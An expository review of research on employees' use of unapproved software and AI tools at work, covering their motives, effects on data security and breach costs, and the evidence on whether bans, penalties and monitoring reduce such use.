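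In Nguyen's survey, people's own norms did not predict whether they intended to use shadow IT. This may be because employees think sharing passwords or reading confidential documents is wrong, while many see nothing wrong with using a helpful tool. If so, using shadow IT would cause little discomfort, and most users would hardly need an excuse.

A survey of 480 users of shadow IT fits this explanation. *Investigating the influence of emotions on Shadow IT usage behaviours* reports that these users felt satisfied regardless of how much control they had over their use. But the survey covered only users, so it would have missed anyone whom shame had stopped from using unapproved tools.

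### Knowing the risk and using the tool anyway

Harm to the organization is not a separate factor in the employee's comparison. If the transcription service leaks the interviews, the analyst's employer and its clients suffer most of the harm, while she faces only the penalty and her own regret. She can therefore fully understand the risk and still open the account. Van Acken and colleagues call this an awareness-action gap and found signs of it at the Dutch firm, which has more than 5,000 staff and handles sensitive client data every day.

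For client projects, 64% of the 450 employees in their survey had installed programs that the firm did not provide, 28% had used outside cloud services and 20% had used self-made tools. For general work, the shares were 46%, 19% and 12%. About a quarter used private devices or private email for work.

The tools people used varied somewhat by rank and department. Senior managers were more likely than expected to install conferencing programs for client projects, and junior staff were less likely. This probably reflects the work more than any attitude to rules, because senior managers spend more time talking to clients, who may use Zoom or Webex. For self-made tools and private devices, the researchers found no significant differences between ranks or departments. They ran a separate test for each kind of tool, situation and grouping, so chance may account for a few of the smaller differences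 they found.

They also interviewed 32 employees. Of these, 23 mentioned data leaks as a risk of shadow IT and 14 mentioned malware. Twenty-one considered themselves reasonably well or well informed about the use of technology. Yet nine contradicted themselves, for instance by explaining a risk and then rationalizing their own use of an unapproved tool. One manager claimed to have a good idea of the rules but admitted to not always following them.

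From the interviews, van Acken and colleagues derived ten mindsets, four of which they consider risk-averse and six risk-taking.

| Type | Mindset | What the employee thinks | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | Consequence avoidance | The possible damage is not worth it | 17 |
| Risk-averse | Knowledge-based conservatism | I know the technology, so I am careful | 8 |
| Risk-averse | Risk transfer | The client wants this tool, so the client should carry the risk | 6 |
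| Risk-averse | Cautious seasoned judgement | I have seen what can go wrong | 4 |
| Risk-taking | Common sense fallacy | Everyone knows what is safe, so we need not discuss it | 11 |
| Risk-taking | Illusion of sufficiency | The firm supplies all my tools, so this does not concern me | 6 |
| Risk-taking | Misguided sense of protection | The firm's systems would stop or warn me | 6 |
| Risk-taking | Performance-driven rule bending | The client's work has to get done | 5 |
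| Risk-taking | Longevity-based invincibility | We have used it for years without trouble | 5 |
| Risk-taking | Cost-driven compromise | It is free | 4 |

(The paper gives both 6 and 8 for risk transfer, but only 6 fits its totals.)

An employee can hold both mindsets, so they are not personality types. The researchers counted 23 interviewees who expressed a risk-averse mindset and 22 who expressed a risk-taking one. Since 31 expressed at least one of the two, 14 expressed both. The same employee may refuse to put client data on an unknown website and still use a free program that the team has had for years.

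Not all six risk-taking mindsets involve a willingness to take risks. An employee who believes that the firm supplies everything does not know they are taking a risk. Rule bending for a client is close to the plea of necessity, and saying "we have used it for years" is a way of denying injury. Risk transfer fits oddly in the cautious group, since the employee often uses the same tool as before, but on the client's laptop. This protects the employee's own firm but does not make the tool safer for the client.

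Van Acken and colleagues write that the mindsets influence the use of shadow IT, but their data cannot show this. The survey was anonymous, so they could not link people's interview answers to the tools those people had reported. Using a tool may also influence the mindset, since someone who has relied on it for years has a strong motive to believe it is harmless.

The researchers recommend training fitted to each department, partly because interviewees often said they had learned about the risks in mandatory courses. But the researchers did not measure whether training reduced the use of unapproved tools. If most interviewees can already name data leaks as a danger, another course on them seems unlikely to change much. Teaching people which tools they may use, and how to ask for others, looks more promising.

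### Not knowing the rule

An employee who does not know that a rule exists expects no penalty and feels no discomfort about breaking it, so neither deterrence nor neutralization affects the decision. If the analyst did not know about the rule, the transcription service would be worth 18 hours to her instead of 9, which is more than the 15 hours she would get from waiting two weeks for approval.

Of the 32 interviewees at the Dutch firm, 17 were unfamiliar with its policy on the use of technology. Some listed their security courses instead of describing the policy, and one guessed that it was to use common sense. Only six could say what shadow IT was. The firm had a written policy and covered it in the training for new employees, but the rules were easy to misunderstand. They forbade outside tools for work while implicitly allowing them for private purposes, so the same program on the same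 laptop could be allowed or forbidden depending on its use. The firm's monitoring could detect the program but not what the employee was using it for.

The monitoring may even have encouraged some employees to use unapproved programs. The firm regularly compared installed software with a list of blocked programs and emailed anyone who had one. An employee who knows this and has received no email might reasonably conclude that a program is allowed, even though it may be missing from the list only because nobody has reviewed it.

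Another interviewee, a senior manager, had apparently not considered the penalty before the interview. During the conversation, the manager realized why it was anonymous and thought that people would "really get punished for this kind of stuff".

Haag and Eckhardt predicted that excuses would have less effect where the rules named the forbidden tools, because almost anything seems defensible under a vague rule. Vance and colleagues ran a small test of a related idea. They added a line to some of their stories, chosen at random, stating that the character knew the act violated the policy. The line made no significant difference to what employees said they would do. Because the researchers assigned the line at random, this comparison can support a conclusion about cause, unlike their other results. But many employees may have recognized the violation without the line.

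### What colleagues do

Few employees decide alone to use an unapproved tool. At the Dutch firm, whole teams had used certain unapproved tools for so long that new members learned them as the normal way of working. A newcomer in that position is following a colleague's instructions more than choosing to break a rule.

Haag, Eckhardt and Schwarz (2019), in *The Acceptance of Justifications among Shadow IT Users and Nonusers*, found that users and nonusers accept excuses for shadow IT for different reasons. Users were influenced by how much they thought other people broke the rules. Nonusers who expected shadow IT to bring benefits accepted the excuses of colleagues who used it.

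This could mean that employees start using unapproved tools because they are useful and keep using them because others do. But the employees chose whether to use the tools, so other explanations are possible. People who break a rule may overestimate how many others break it, since this makes their own conduct look normal. Users may also know more about how common the practice is, because they talk to other users.

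Nguyen's results fit the idea that colleagues matter. People's intention to use shadow IT rose with the performance they expected from it, how easy they thought it would be to use, and subjective norms, meaning what they believed important others thought they should do. The first two correspond to gain and effort in the analyst's comparison. Approval from others probably reduces the discomfort, because it is hard to feel like a rule-breaker when the whole team uses the same tool.

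Still, a correlation between colleagues does not prove that they influence each other. Members of a team usually have the same tasks, the same inadequate official software and the same wait for approval, so they could all arrive at the same unapproved tool independently. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow a team over time to see whether use spreads from person to person, or compare teams with equally poor official tools.

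### Workload and strain

A heavy workload should make an unapproved tool more attractive, since saving time and avoiding delays matter more to a busy employee. It may also frustrate employees. Haag and Eckhardt (2014), in *Normalizing the Shadows*, draw on theories of frustration in organizations and describe shadow IT as a reaction to constraints at work. A frustrated employee may use whatever is at hand without weighing the risks and benefits.

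The survey of 345 employees in Nigeria, *Understanding Shadow IT usage*, applies a similar idea from criminology. Strain theory, which Robert Merton developed in the 1930s, holds that people turn to deviant behavior when obstacles keep them from reaching their goals. The employees rated statements about overload, strain, access to IT and their own use of unapproved tools from 1 to 5. On a scale like the one Vance and colleagues used, strain had a coefficient of 0.41 with shadow IT, and overload had 0.225. Good access to official IT had a coefficient of only −0.087. This result is statistically significant only because the study used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

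The study concludes that overload leads to strain, which leads employees to shadow IT, but its respondents' answers fit other explanations too. Juggling several unapproved tools and worrying about getting caught might cause the strain. Ambitious employees might take on more work and also look harder for better software.

The questions create another problem. One statement meant to measure overload was about needing IT to meet unachievable deadlines, and one meant to measure strain was about feeling stressed by having to complete tasks with IT. Someone who does a lot of computer work at their job is likely to agree with both, and has more occasions to use an unapproved tool. The measures of overload, strain and unapproved tool use could therefore rise together even if overload had no effect.

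The study's figures are also inconsistent. In this kind of model, the indirect effect of overload through strain should equal the link from overload to strain multiplied by the link from strain to shadow IT. The values in the study's table give 0.41 × 0.41, or about 0.17, but the study reports the indirect effect as 0.215 in one place and 0.235 in another. It also reports two different values for the link from overload to strain. It is still plausible that overworked employees are quicker to use unapproved tools, but this survey is poor evidence of how much a lighter workload would reduce that use.

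## What unapproved tools do to work, data and security

Most people who use an unapproved tool expect to work better with it. A laboratory experiment supports this expectation, though it leaves open how much of the improvement is due to the tool. *Are Shadow System Users the Better IS Users?* (Haag, Eckhardt and Bozoyan, 2015) compared participants who used only a mandatory system with participants who broke the rules by using another system alongside it or instead of it. The rule-breakers performed significantly better, both in what they produced and in how they did the task. They were also more intrinsically motivated, meaning they cared about the task for its own sake, and they accepted excuses for breaking rules more readily.

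### The tool or the person

Earlier that year, Haag and Eckhardt had published a plan for an experiment of this kind. Each student would sit alone at a computer and try to email several files through an approved mail system. One file would exceed the system's size limit, so nobody could finish the task in the approved way. But the computer would have open internet access, so students could switch to a private email account or a cloud service. Everyone who sent all the files in time would enter a lottery. The researchers would record the screen to see which tools students used, instead of asking them afterwards.

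If the published experiment used this task, the rule-breakers' better results are not very surprising. Students who obeyed would fail on one file unless they thought to split or compress it. The experiment would then show that people do better with a tool that can do the job, but it would be weak evidence about offices where the official tool is merely slow or awkward.

The difference in motivation also makes it harder to tell how much the tool itself helped. Participants chose for themselves whether to break the rule, and people who care about a task may do it better with any tool. In the file-sending task, motivation alone could not get the large file through the mail system, but it probably influenced who looked for another way, so the tool and the person would both have contributed.

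The plan included a way to separate the effect of using other tools from the effect of motivation. The researchers would randomly assign students to receive either an explicit ban on other tools or only strict instructions for the task. If fewer students used other tools under the ban, and the banned group also did worse as a whole, motivation could not easily explain the result, because random assignment makes the two groups about equally motivated on average. Comparing people who chose the tool with people who did not leaves motivation as a possible explanation.

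Experiments on AI tools provide further evidence that does not depend on who chose to break a rule. They are relevant here because a chatbot drafts a report equally well whether or not the IT department has approved it. Canale and Soulis cite two experiments on programming, both with older AI models. In one, AI assistance made programmers 55.8% faster at a well-defined task. In the other, a randomized trial, experienced developers working on mature software took 19% longer with AI. Today's tools are much better, but the mixed results are a reason not to assume that a tool saves time just because an employee went to some trouble to get it.

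### Lower ratings in an accounting department

Results from real workplaces are less favorable. *Conform or Workaround?* covers 228 accountants in 57 groups at a Chinese electricity company that had introduced a new ERP finance module a few months earlier. The company strongly encouraged the accountants to use the module but did not require it. Some used it as they had been trained to. Some adapted it to their needs, for example by storing payment terms in unused data fields. Others tracked unpaid bills in spreadsheets or on paper. Many did more than one of these.

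The researchers asked the accountants how much they worked outside the system, bent it, or used it as taught. Three months later, their group leaders rated the quantity, quality and accuracy of each accountant's work, and how well they worked with others. Accountants who worked more outside the system received slightly lower ratings, while those who bent it more or used it more as taught received slightly higher ones. The company's own annual assessments showed much the same pattern, as did a survey of 220 employees at a multinational corporation in China.

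The effects are probably smaller than the study suggests. It reports a 10% drop in performance for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of extra work outside the system. This figure appears to come from multiplying the coefficient, −0.07, by the standard deviation. If so, the drop is about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, which is much less than 10%.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Accountants who struggled with their work may have retreated to familiar spreadsheets. Or leaders may have marked people down for avoiding the new system, whatever the quality of their work. This is plausible because in an experiment reported in *Shadow IT Use, Outcome Effects, and Subjective Performance Evaluation* (Allen, Burton and colleagues, 2019), students who played managers gave smaller bonuses to users of unapproved systems. Because the company did not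 require its accountants to use the module, some of their spreadsheets may not have been shadow IT.

The laboratory and accounting findings can both be true, because a tool can speed up one person's task while slowing down the group's work. A participant in an experiment only has to finish a task, but an accountant's figures also have to reach colleagues. If the figures are in a private spreadsheet, somebody must enter them into the shared system later, or colleagues must do without them. Using the official system in unintended ways avoids most of this problem because the data stay where others can find them.

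### Data that leaves the organization

When an employee uploads a client's file to a chatbot through a private account, a copy is stored on the servers of a provider that has no contract with the employer. The employer's access controls and deletion rules do not apply to that copy, and the employee keeps the account after changing jobs. Often nothing bad happens. But if someone breaks into the account or the provider's systems, the employer may not find out. If it does, it will struggle to tell which clients to warn, because it has no record of what the employee uploaded.

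In the best-known example, from 2023, Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Canale and Soulis attribute the ban to the upload itself and do not mention anyone outside the company misusing the code.

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), by Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, draws on interviews with 32 senior staff at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services, held between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one of the organizations had noticed unapproved AI use. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets, regulatory submissions and internal surveys to public chatbots. One organization found in its logs "a huge volume of documents" going into ChatGPT. At another, software that checks for sensitive data leaving the network raised more than 1,300 alerts in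 a month, although an alert is not necessarily a leak.

One organization had a privacy breach when employees shared programming material that contained personal information. Most interviewees considered the incidents minor, and none reported a major one. One interviewee explained that the most sensitive systems were locked down and only a few well-trained people could use them.

These judgments deserve some weight, since the interviewees were responsible for AI risk and had seen the logs. But they may have had reasons to play down incidents at their own organizations, and company monitoring does not cover an employee who photographs a screen with a private phone. They also could not know what would happen to the uploaded data, since a leak can stay harmless for years and become serious when someone finds a use for the information.

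Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues are more worried about the missing records than about any single upload. Operators of essential services must be able to show regulators how their systems work and, after an incident, reconstruct what happened. If an engineer used a chatbot to prepare a technical document and left no record, an investigator might not be able to find where an error came from. None of the interviewees described an investigation that failed for this reason, so the worry is plausible but untested.

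### Errors in unchecked spreadsheets

An unapproved spreadsheet can do damage even if no data leaves the organization. For example, an employee might export production costs from the official system and add them up with a formula that leaves out the last row. Nobody reviews the spreadsheet, because nobody outside the team knows it exists. The total goes into a report, and a manager who relies on it sets the product's price below what it costs to make.

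*The Impact of Shadow IT Systems on Perceived Information Credibility and Managerial Decision Making* (Myers, Starliper and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments with reports on product costs. Participants found reports from an unapproved system less credible than reports from an official one. They were also less willing to rely on them and less influenced by them when making decisions. But knowing that a report came from an unapproved system did not make participants more likely to find simple arithmetic errors in it.

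The participants discounted the unapproved reports as a whole but still missed the errors in them. If their distrust had led them to check the figures, they could have rejected the wrong ones and used the right ones. A company could therefore ignore an employee's accurate analysis and also act on a faulty one.

*Shadow IT and Data Credibility*, a conference paper that appears to be an earlier version of this work, gives an example of the first kind of loss. Participants had to choose which of two product lines to discontinue. They were significantly more likely to drop a product if the report on it came from an unapproved system, even when that report showed more favorable costs.

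The experiments measure only how people react to a report. They do not show whether unapproved spreadsheets contain more mistakes than official systems, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. They also do not show how often such errors affect real decisions. In a company, a manager may also know and trust the colleague who made the spreadsheet, or may not know that the figures came from a spreadsheet.

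### Dependence on one employee and diverging copies

The popular web application that one employee wrote at an Australian utility shows how a useful tool can become fragile. If its author had resigned and the company had then reorganized the databases it used, the application might have stopped working or, worse, kept running and shown wrong figures. The remaining staff would have had to put off their own work to figure out an undocumented program.

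The risk from an unapproved tool grows as the tool succeeds, often before the IT department knows it exists. One interviewee in the Australian infrastructure study described employees who built their own AI systems for searching documents. The organization learned about these systems only when the employees wanted to share them. By then, a tool that suited one person may need maintenance and access controls that its author never planned. Chua and colleagues note that people who get their own systems often overlook maintenance costs, legal consequences and compatibility with other systems, and that the IT department often has to resolve the resulting problems.

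Official systems can also depend on one person. A small IT department may have a single expert on an old database. But because the department knows about the database, it can prepare for the expert's departure by training a second person or writing a manual, which it can't do for a tool an employee has kept secret.

Copies of data cause trouble more gradually. An accountant exports a list of unpaid bills to a spreadsheet on Monday, and a customer pays on Tuesday. The official system records the payment but the spreadsheet doesn't, so on Wednesday the accountant sends the customer a reminder. If the accountant also corrects an address in the spreadsheet, each copy has an update that the other lacks. Combining them takes longer the more people have edited both.

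The private copy is sometimes better than the official one. The analyst at the Australian transport utility kept a delivery spreadsheet because SAP showed incoming goods too late. Deleting it would have removed the inconsistency but left the analyst with worse information.

These examples show how the harm can happen, but not how often it does. To measure how often tools fail when their creators leave, a researcher would have to list an organization's unapproved tools, follow them for several years and record which ones failed after a departure. To measure how often copies diverge, a researcher would only need to compare a sample of spreadsheets with the official records.

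### What breaches cost

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives the most precise-looking figure for the harm from shadow AI, meaning AI tools used without the organization's approval. A data breach cost an organization $4.44 million on average, and organizations with a high level of shadow AI paid $670,000 more than those with little or none. Twenty percent of the organizations attributed a breach to incidents involving shadow AI. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organizations for the study, which IBM sponsored and analyzed.

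All 600 organizations had suffered a breach, so the study can compare how much breaches cost but cannot show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. A company whose employees use unapproved chatbots every day without a breach would not be in the sample.

Even the difference in cost may have nothing to do with shadow AI. The average breach cost $10.22 million in the United States, at least $5.78 million more than the average elsewhere. If shadow AI had no effect, but the share of American organizations was 12 percentage points higher in the group with a lot of it, a comparison that did not adjust for country would still show a gap of about $690,000. Differences in size or industry could have a similar effect.

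The causation could also be reversed. A costly breach usually leads to a long investigation, and investigators who search for longer will find more unapproved tools. The organizations with the costliest breaches would then report the most shadow AI, even if they had no more of it than anyone else.

One detail in the report does fit a causal explanation. When a breach involved shadow AI, the stolen data were most often spread across several environments, such as a public cloud and the company's own servers. Breaches of data stored across several environments took 276 days to identify and contain and cost $5.05 million on average, compared with 217 days and $4.01 million for data held only on the company's premises. Copies nobody has listed plausibly take longer to find. But a company that uses many cloud services may have both more scattered data and more shadow AI, without one causing the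 other.

The size of the effect is also unclear. *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives a lower figure from the same IBM study, an average of $200,000 added by shadow AI incidents. The two numbers presumably come from different comparisons. The larger one compares high use with low or no use, and quoting it without saying so makes the typical cost of shadow AI look more than three times as high.

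The next edition, published in July 2026, put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, based on breaches at 602 organizations between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled to 43%, and that their average cost rose. Part of the increase may reflect organizations getting better at recognizing shadow AI. IBM's own announcement concentrates on attackers who use AI and does not mention shadow AI.

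*Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists the spread of shadow AI among the causes of record breach costs. This is doubtful because IBM had already described a swift rise of shadow AI in its 2025 edition, and the average cost fell by 9% that year. Shadow AI may have pushed costs up in both years, but the yearly averages cannot show it.

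IBM also has a commercial interest in the subject because, as Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out, it sells the kinds of security products that the findings favor. The numbers could still be right, and the interviews may well be the largest collection of breach costs that anyone has. But readers should distinguish the finding that organizations with more shadow AI had costlier breaches from the interpretation that shadow AI added $670,000. To support that interpretation, a study would have to measure shadow AI before any breach, include organizations that never had one, and compare organizations of similar size, industry and country.

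### Users' own precautions

Some employees try to limit the risks themselves. In *Investigating the influence of emotions on Shadow IT usage behaviours*, Barlette, Berthevas and colleagues found that among 480 users of shadow IT, those who saw more of a threat in their tools were more likely to take security measures and less inclined to manage their worry instead of the danger. The study attributes this to self-interest, because the tool makes people more efficient and they want to keep that advantage. Users who felt more in control of their use also reported better performance.

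The finding suggests that employees who break the rules are not always careless, but it shows only that perceived threat and precautions are linked, not how many users are careful. It also relies on self-reports. If precautions depend on seeing a threat, employees who see none are the least likely to take any. At the Dutch professional services firm, some interviewees assumed that the firm's systems would stop or warn them if a tool was dangerous.

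Even a careful employee cannot check how a provider stores a document or make the provider sign a contract with their employer. They can remove the names from the document before uploading it, or choose a strong password, but they cannot easily ask the security team whether these precautions are good enough, because asking would reveal the tool.

### Measured and asserted effects

Writers on shadow IT claim many other effects, and Allen and colleagues collect several from earlier work. According to that work, unapproved systems create opportunities for fraud and compromise the data in official systems, but also allow more efficient and innovative solutions. These claims may all be true. Writers also often claim cost savings, but these savings are expected rather than measured.

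The measured effects are hard to weigh against each other. The benefits are differences in how well individuals do a task, whereas IBM's figure is in dollars per breached organization. Nobody can convert one into the other without knowing how often unapproved tools lead to a breach.

| Effect | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Better results on a task | Experiment by Haag and colleagues | Measured, but participants chose whether to use the tool |
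| Lower performance ratings | Surveys in *Conform or Workaround?* | Measured and small; cause unclear |
| Less trust in reports | Experiments by Myers and colleagues | Measured, with good evidence of cause |
| Errors that readers miss | Experiments by Myers and colleagues | Measured with planted errors; real frequency unknown |
| Sensitive data sent to outside providers | Interviews by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues | Documented; later damage unknown |
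| Costlier breaches | Study by IBM | Correlation among breached organizations |
| Dependence on one employee | Individual cases | Asserted |
| Diverging copies of data | Individual cases | Asserted |
| Innovation and cost savings | Individual cases and users' expectations | Asserted |

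## What happens when an organization prohibits the tools

A manager who finds that staff have pasted client files into a public chatbot may well want to ban it, as Samsung did in 2023. Announcing a ban takes an afternoon and usually costs less than buying a substitute. Checking whether staff have stopped is much harder, because anyone still using the chatbot now has a reason to hide it.

### The parts of a ban

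Prohibition can include four measures. A rule states which tools employees may not use. A technical block stops company computers from opening a website or installing a program. Monitoring means checking logs and devices for signs of use. Penalties range from a warning to dismissal. An organization can adopt any of these measures without the others, and each affects a different part of an employee's choice between the unapproved tool and the official route.

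| Part | What it changes for the employee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Ends ignorance and makes use feel wrong | Does little to people who know the rule and have an excuse |
| Technical block | Adds effort | Covers only the company's devices and networks |
| Monitoring | Raises the chance of detection | Misses private devices and may cause resentment |
| Penalty | Raises the cost of detection | Matters little if nobody expects detection |

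None of the four gives the employee another way to do the task, so the analyst would still have to transcribe the recorded interviews. In that example, a block would have to add more than 6 hours of effort before she preferred to wait for the official tool, but she can open the same website on her own phone in about a minute.

The parts of a ban also depend on one another. A penalty needs monitoring, and monitoring needs a rule precise enough to define a violation. A block needs an up-to-date list of forbidden tools, which is hard to maintain when new AI services appear every week.

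### The case for prohibition

Employees have less reason to be careful with data than the organization would like, because most of the harm from a leak falls on others. If people obey a ban, it solves this problem without anyone having to judge each upload.

A ban makes most sense where a single breach would outweigh years of saved time. In an invented example, a chatbot saves 200 hospital employees 50 hours a year each, and at $50 an hour the hospital gains $500,000 a year. If a leak of patient records would cost $20 million, a ban pays for itself once it lowers the yearly chance of a leak by 2.5 percentage points. A design studio with the same gains, for which a leak would cost $1 million, would need a reduction of 50 points, and few studios face a risk that high to begin with.

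In regulated work, employees may also be more willing to obey a ban. Staff at the medical products manufacturer, for example, avoided unapproved tools for anything critical to patient safety.

In its calculation, the hospital assumes that the ban works. If half the staff keep using the chatbot on private phones, the hospital loses half the gain but may keep more than half the risk, because it can no longer see what they upload.

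A ban may also persuade employees that a tool is dangerous. Haag and Eckhardt (2014), in *Sensitizing Employees’ Corporate IS Security Risk Perception*, asked 115 computer users in Germany about their employers' policies on cloud services and whether they agreed that using such services at work could harm security (1 = strongly agree, 5 = strongly disagree).

| Employer's policy on cloud services | Employees | Average rating (lower means more perceived risk) |
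|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 12 | 1.5 |
| Not regulated | 39 | 2.4 |
| Recommended | 9 | 2.7 |
| Permitted | 23 | 2.9 |
| Obligatory | 20 | 3.2 |

The other 12 employees did not know the policy. Employees under a ban perceived significantly more risk than those whose employers permitted or required cloud services, but did not differ significantly from the other two groups.

Haag and Eckhardt conclude that a total ban seems to be the best practice for security. Their evidence does not establish this, because they measured how risky employees thought cloud services were, not whether they used them. Employees can consider a tool risky and still use it. At the Dutch professional services firm, many employees knew the risks, yet unapproved programs were still common.

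The ban may not even explain the difference in perceived risk. An employer with very sensitive data is more likely to prohibit cloud services, and its staff would probably worry about them even without a ban. Twelve people are also too few to give much confidence in the result, and only about 5% of those invited took part.

The study also included interviews with 16 experts at a computer trade fair, who judged which of the five policies were appropriate. Their answers do not strengthen the case for a ban. Nine accepted prohibition, fewer than accepted any other policy, while all 16 accepted recommending cloud services. The most experienced experts were especially doubtful about prohibition.

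Perceived risk was much more strongly related to the IT department's encouragement to use cloud services (coefficient −0.60) than to knowing that the organization had a general security policy (0.15). Haag and Eckhardt infer that IT staff should advise employees against risky services. But the survey covered only encouragement, so employees whose IT department had warned against the cloud could give the same answers as those whose IT department had never mentioned it.

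### How much penalties matter

Neither Vance and colleagues nor Nguyen found a significant relationship between expected penalties and the intention to break the rules, but other researchers did. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can show whether there is an overall pattern.

*A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 35 studies with 10,547 participants. It separately estimated how strongly following security rules correlated with formal punishment by the employer and with informal punishment, such as losing the respect of colleagues or a chance of promotion.

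| What employees expect | Number of studies | Correlation with compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Formal punishment is likely | 33 | 0.33 |
| Formal punishment is severe | 28 | 0.29 |
| Informal punishment is likely | 4 | 0.31 |
| Informal punishment is severe | 4 | 0.23 |
| Punishment is swift | 4 | 0.22 |

All five correlations are positive, as the theory predicts, but small to medium. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that is associated with that factor, which is about 11% for the likelihood of formal punishment and about 8% for its severity. Other meta-analyses in the field disagree about whether effects of this size deserve much attention.

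The severity of punishment matters less for well-meaning employees, who are typically the ones using shadow IT. Severity had a correlation with compliance of 0.40 in studies of partly or wholly malicious acts, such as copying software illegally, but 0.24 in the other studies. The correlation for likelihood of punishment showed no such drop. More frequent checks therefore look more promising than harsher penalties for well-meaning employees.

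Even this advice needs some caution, because the non-malicious group includes studies of whether people intend to follow security rules in general. The likelihood of punishment correlated at 0.41 with compliance in studies that asked about following rules, but at only 0.27 in studies that asked about breaking them. The second number is probably the better guide to how someone about to open an unapproved account will behave.

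The same policy may also work differently in different countries, so a multinational company should not assume that a warning from headquarters has the same effect in every office. In countries where people more readily accept unequal power, the correlation for likely punishment was 0.56, compared with 0.29 elsewhere, though the higher figure comes from only eight studies.

Trang and Brendel left out the effects of experimental manipulations, so their results are correlations between the punishment people expect and what they report doing or intend to do. These correlations may arise because conscientious employees take threats of punishment more seriously. Researchers have to vary the penalty themselves to learn whether raising it changes behavior.

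For *Shadow IT Behavior of Financial Executives in Germany and Italy*, Castellano, Felden and Pinsker asked 229 executives to imagine working in the finance department of a company that allowed only approved software. A new analysis program would speed up their work. The IT department would need several weeks to buy and install it, but the executives could do so themselves in half a day. On a scale from 0 to 10, the German executives rated their likelihood of installing it themselves at 6.0 on average, and the Italians at 4.6.

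The executives then read about the consequences of breaking the policy. Half of them, chosen at random, read a harsh version in which violators got formal warnings and could lose their jobs after three. The other half read a mild version in which violators only had to meet the head of their department. The average likelihood fell to 4.5 among the Germans and 3.5 among the Italians, but the harsh version had no significantly greater effect than the mild one.

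Perhaps any sign of enforcement makes people hesitate, and the severity of the punishment adds little. The experiment cannot confirm this, because every executive read about some consequence. Without a group that read about none, the fall might just reflect executives reconsidering their answers when asked the same question again.

Finally, the executives were told at random that other people's downloads of the program had led to either many data breaches or none, and this made a clear difference. The published statistics imply a gap of roughly two points on the scale between the two groups. Some of that gap may come from reassurance, since the executives who heard of no breaches had reason to feel safer than before. But the result suggests that employers who have evidence of what a tool has done to others should explain it, and not rely on threats alone.

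General awareness of security was a poor substitute for specific information. German executives who attached more importance to cybersecurity were initially more likely to install the program than other German executives (6.6 against 5.3), while among the Italians they were less likely. Castellano and colleagues suggest that German executives are used to providing their own analysis tools and trust themselves to do so. The executives were stating intentions about an imaginary company, so they risked neither their jobs nor a real data leak.

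### Whether bans provoke defiance

Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that a restriction has removed. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966. People feel reactance only if they believed they had the freedom, so banning a chatbot that a team has used for a year should provoke more of it than banning a program nobody has tried. People can restore the freedom by using the tool anyway. They may also come to want the tool more, or take their anger out on the organization in other ways.

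A strict ban could increase the use of unapproved tools if reactance, the urge to restore a lost freedom, is strong. An online experiment with 715 US workers tested a similar prediction for personal use of social media at work. Each worker read a randomly assigned scenario with one of three levels of restriction and one of three levels of punishment. On average, workers did not try to restore the lost freedom. When the employer both restricted social media and punished violations, workers were most willing to comply, intended to use social media least, and found it least attractive.

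This is good evidence against the idea that people generally want whatever their employer forbids. It is weaker evidence about work tools, because giving up social media during office hours leaves no work unfinished. The average could also hide a minority who react strongly, and even a handful of such people may be a concern for an organization with sensitive data.

Cho and Park (2024), in *The impact of information privacy concerns on information systems use behaviors*, surveyed two groups of employees, of 301 and 302 people, whose employers monitored their computer use. Reactance, the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom, helped explain the links between privacy concerns and both shadow IT use and less effective use of official systems. Both links were weaker among employees who considered the organization's procedures fair.

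Monitoring might therefore lead some employees to use the tools it is supposed to detect. But employees who already use unapproved tools have more reason to resent monitoring, which would produce the same pattern. Everyone in both surveys was monitored, so the results do not show whether unmonitored employees use fewer unapproved tools.

Anger about new rules can also lead employees to abuse the organization's computers, which is worse than shadow IT. In *Leveraging fairness and reactance theories to deter reactive computer abuse*, Lowry, Posey and colleagues (2015) studied this kind of retaliation against stricter security policies among 553 professionals. The severity, likelihood and speed of punishment had no significant influence on it. Employees who trusted the organization retaliated less, and they trusted it more when it had explained the new policy adequately. Advance notice made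 employees think better of the explanation.

This kind of survey cannot prove that explanations prevent retaliation, since employees who already trust their employer may find any explanation adequate. But explaining a ban takes very little effort, so an employer does not need strong evidence before trying it.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

From March 31 to April 28, 2023, people in Italy could not use ChatGPT in the normal way because the country's data protection authority had objected to how OpenAI collected and used personal data (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024, *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*). This made it possible to observe what people actually did, whereas experiments and surveys mostly reveal what people say they would do.

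The first analysis of the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), came out while the ban was still in force. It compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, using data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. According to the paper's summary, the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

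The 50% drop applies only to releases, meaning finished versions of software that others can download, and only to developers who had listed an organization on their profile. On an average day, 2.4% of these developers published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Their other activity did not change significantly, nor did any measure for developers who had listed no organization.

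Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this result in a later version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which expanded the data to more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced programmers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. The effect shrank after that. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, although they seem to have resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects.

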